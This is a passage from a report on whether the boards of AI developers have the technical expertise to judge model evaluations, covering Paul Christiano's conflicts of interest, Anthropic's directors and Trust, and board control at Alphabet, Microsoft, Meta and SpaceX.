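Christiano's career illustrates how hard it is to find an expert on the most advanced AI models who has no connection with the companies that build them. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR later separated from it and is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano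 was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and served until 2024.

He left OpenAI five years ago, so he would pass the New York Stock Exchange's three-year test for former employees. But he will be judging models whose training is based partly on his own work, and he may have to weigh findings from an organisation he helped to start.

These ties do not seem to have made him lenient. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called the figures a rough statement of his beliefs. He is both a technical expert and an advocate for concern about existential risk, and Mowshowitz wanted both on the board in 2024.

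Kolter has mostly studied how safeguards fail under attack, while Christiano has mostly studied how training shapes a model's goals, so Christiano adds more to the committee than a second expert with Kolter's background would.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced AI models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will recuse himself there from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, whichever company made them. This is the right precaution, but experts are scarce, and the government can no longer use one of its best-qualified people for this work.

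Companies could recruit more university researchers like Kolter, who usually have not worked for a developer. But many of them have never trained a model as large as those the leading companies build, and they can't study unreleased models from outside. Access to the company's research would help them catch up if they had time to use it.

### Anthropic's directors and its trust

A list of Anthropic's leaders that Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, last updated on 18 May 2026 names seven directors.

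| Director | Main job | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | AI researcher |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | Knows the company's work as an executive |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Technology investing |
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | Software engineer who built large data systems |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trained in computer science, then ran companies |
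| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Physician who has overseen drug development |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | Finance and government |

Dario Amodei is the Anthropic director best able to judge an evaluation of an AI model, but he is also the chief executive whose claims the board has to check. Of the others, Kreps comes closest to being an independent technical director. He could probably follow an engineering report and notice a gap in it, but he has not made a career in AI research. Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, where regulators expect a company to decide what counts as success before it runs a trial, and he could ask whether Anthropic's researchers had done the same.

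Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of these directors. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors, and the number it could elect grew over time and as the company raised money. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

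This arrangement makes it easier for the directors the Trust appointed to speak up, because they don't owe their seats to the chief executive and needn't fear that he will replace them. OpenAI's directors have less of this protection, because Altman sits on the Foundation board that appoints them.

But the trustees have not used their power to add an AI researcher. When Liddell joined, Daniela Amodei praised his record at "the intersection of technology, public service, and governance". Her praise resembles Spencer Stuart's advice to choose people who have led organisations through change rather than specialists. The trustees advise the board, and one with a background in AI safety could point out a weak argument, but they don't vote on the company's decisions.

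METR's findings will be most useful when they contradict Anthropic's chief executive, and the outside directors would then have to decide between two groups of AI researchers without a researcher of their own. Anthropic could reply that its board needs specialists less than others do, because METR's team works inside the company and its chief executive understands the research, but the directors would still have to settle such a disagreement themselves. The Trust could fix this by appointing one AI researcher to the board.

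### The larger companies

At Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, AI is only part of what the board oversees. In 2025 the chair of Alphabet, which owns Google, was the computer scientist John Hennessy. He shared the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, for work on processor design. He is an independent director who could question a technical report with confidence, although his specialty is hardware. But Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes, so he and the other outside directors can't overrule them.

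Microsoft's board in 2025 included Reid Hoffman, who knows the AI industry well but also has ties throughout it. He left OpenAI's board in 2023, and he co-founded the AI start-up Inflection. Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and most of its staff in 2024.

Meta's outside directors in 2025 included several people who had founded or run software companies, but no leading AI researcher. Mark Zuckerberg was chief executive and chair and controlled most of the shareholder votes, so a director with technical expertise could warn him or resign in protest but could not stop him.

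The same is probably true at SpaceX, which acquired Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Musk has long controlled SpaceX's votes. Its directors have overseen dangerous engineering and may know how to ask what happens when a part fails. But even the people who train a large AI model can't fully explain its behaviour, whereas rocket engineers can usually work out what each part is supposed to do.

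Few large companies have a director with a background in AI. In 2026, Axios cited a figure of 13% of S&P 500 companies, or about 65, with AI-related expertise on their boards. Fewer still are likely to have a director who could question the evaluation of an advanced model, since an executive who has managed an AI project may count as having that expertise. Most large companies buy AI systems rather than build them, and a good adviser may be all they need. If they all tried to recruit AI researchers as directors, they would be competing with the few developers that need those researchers most.
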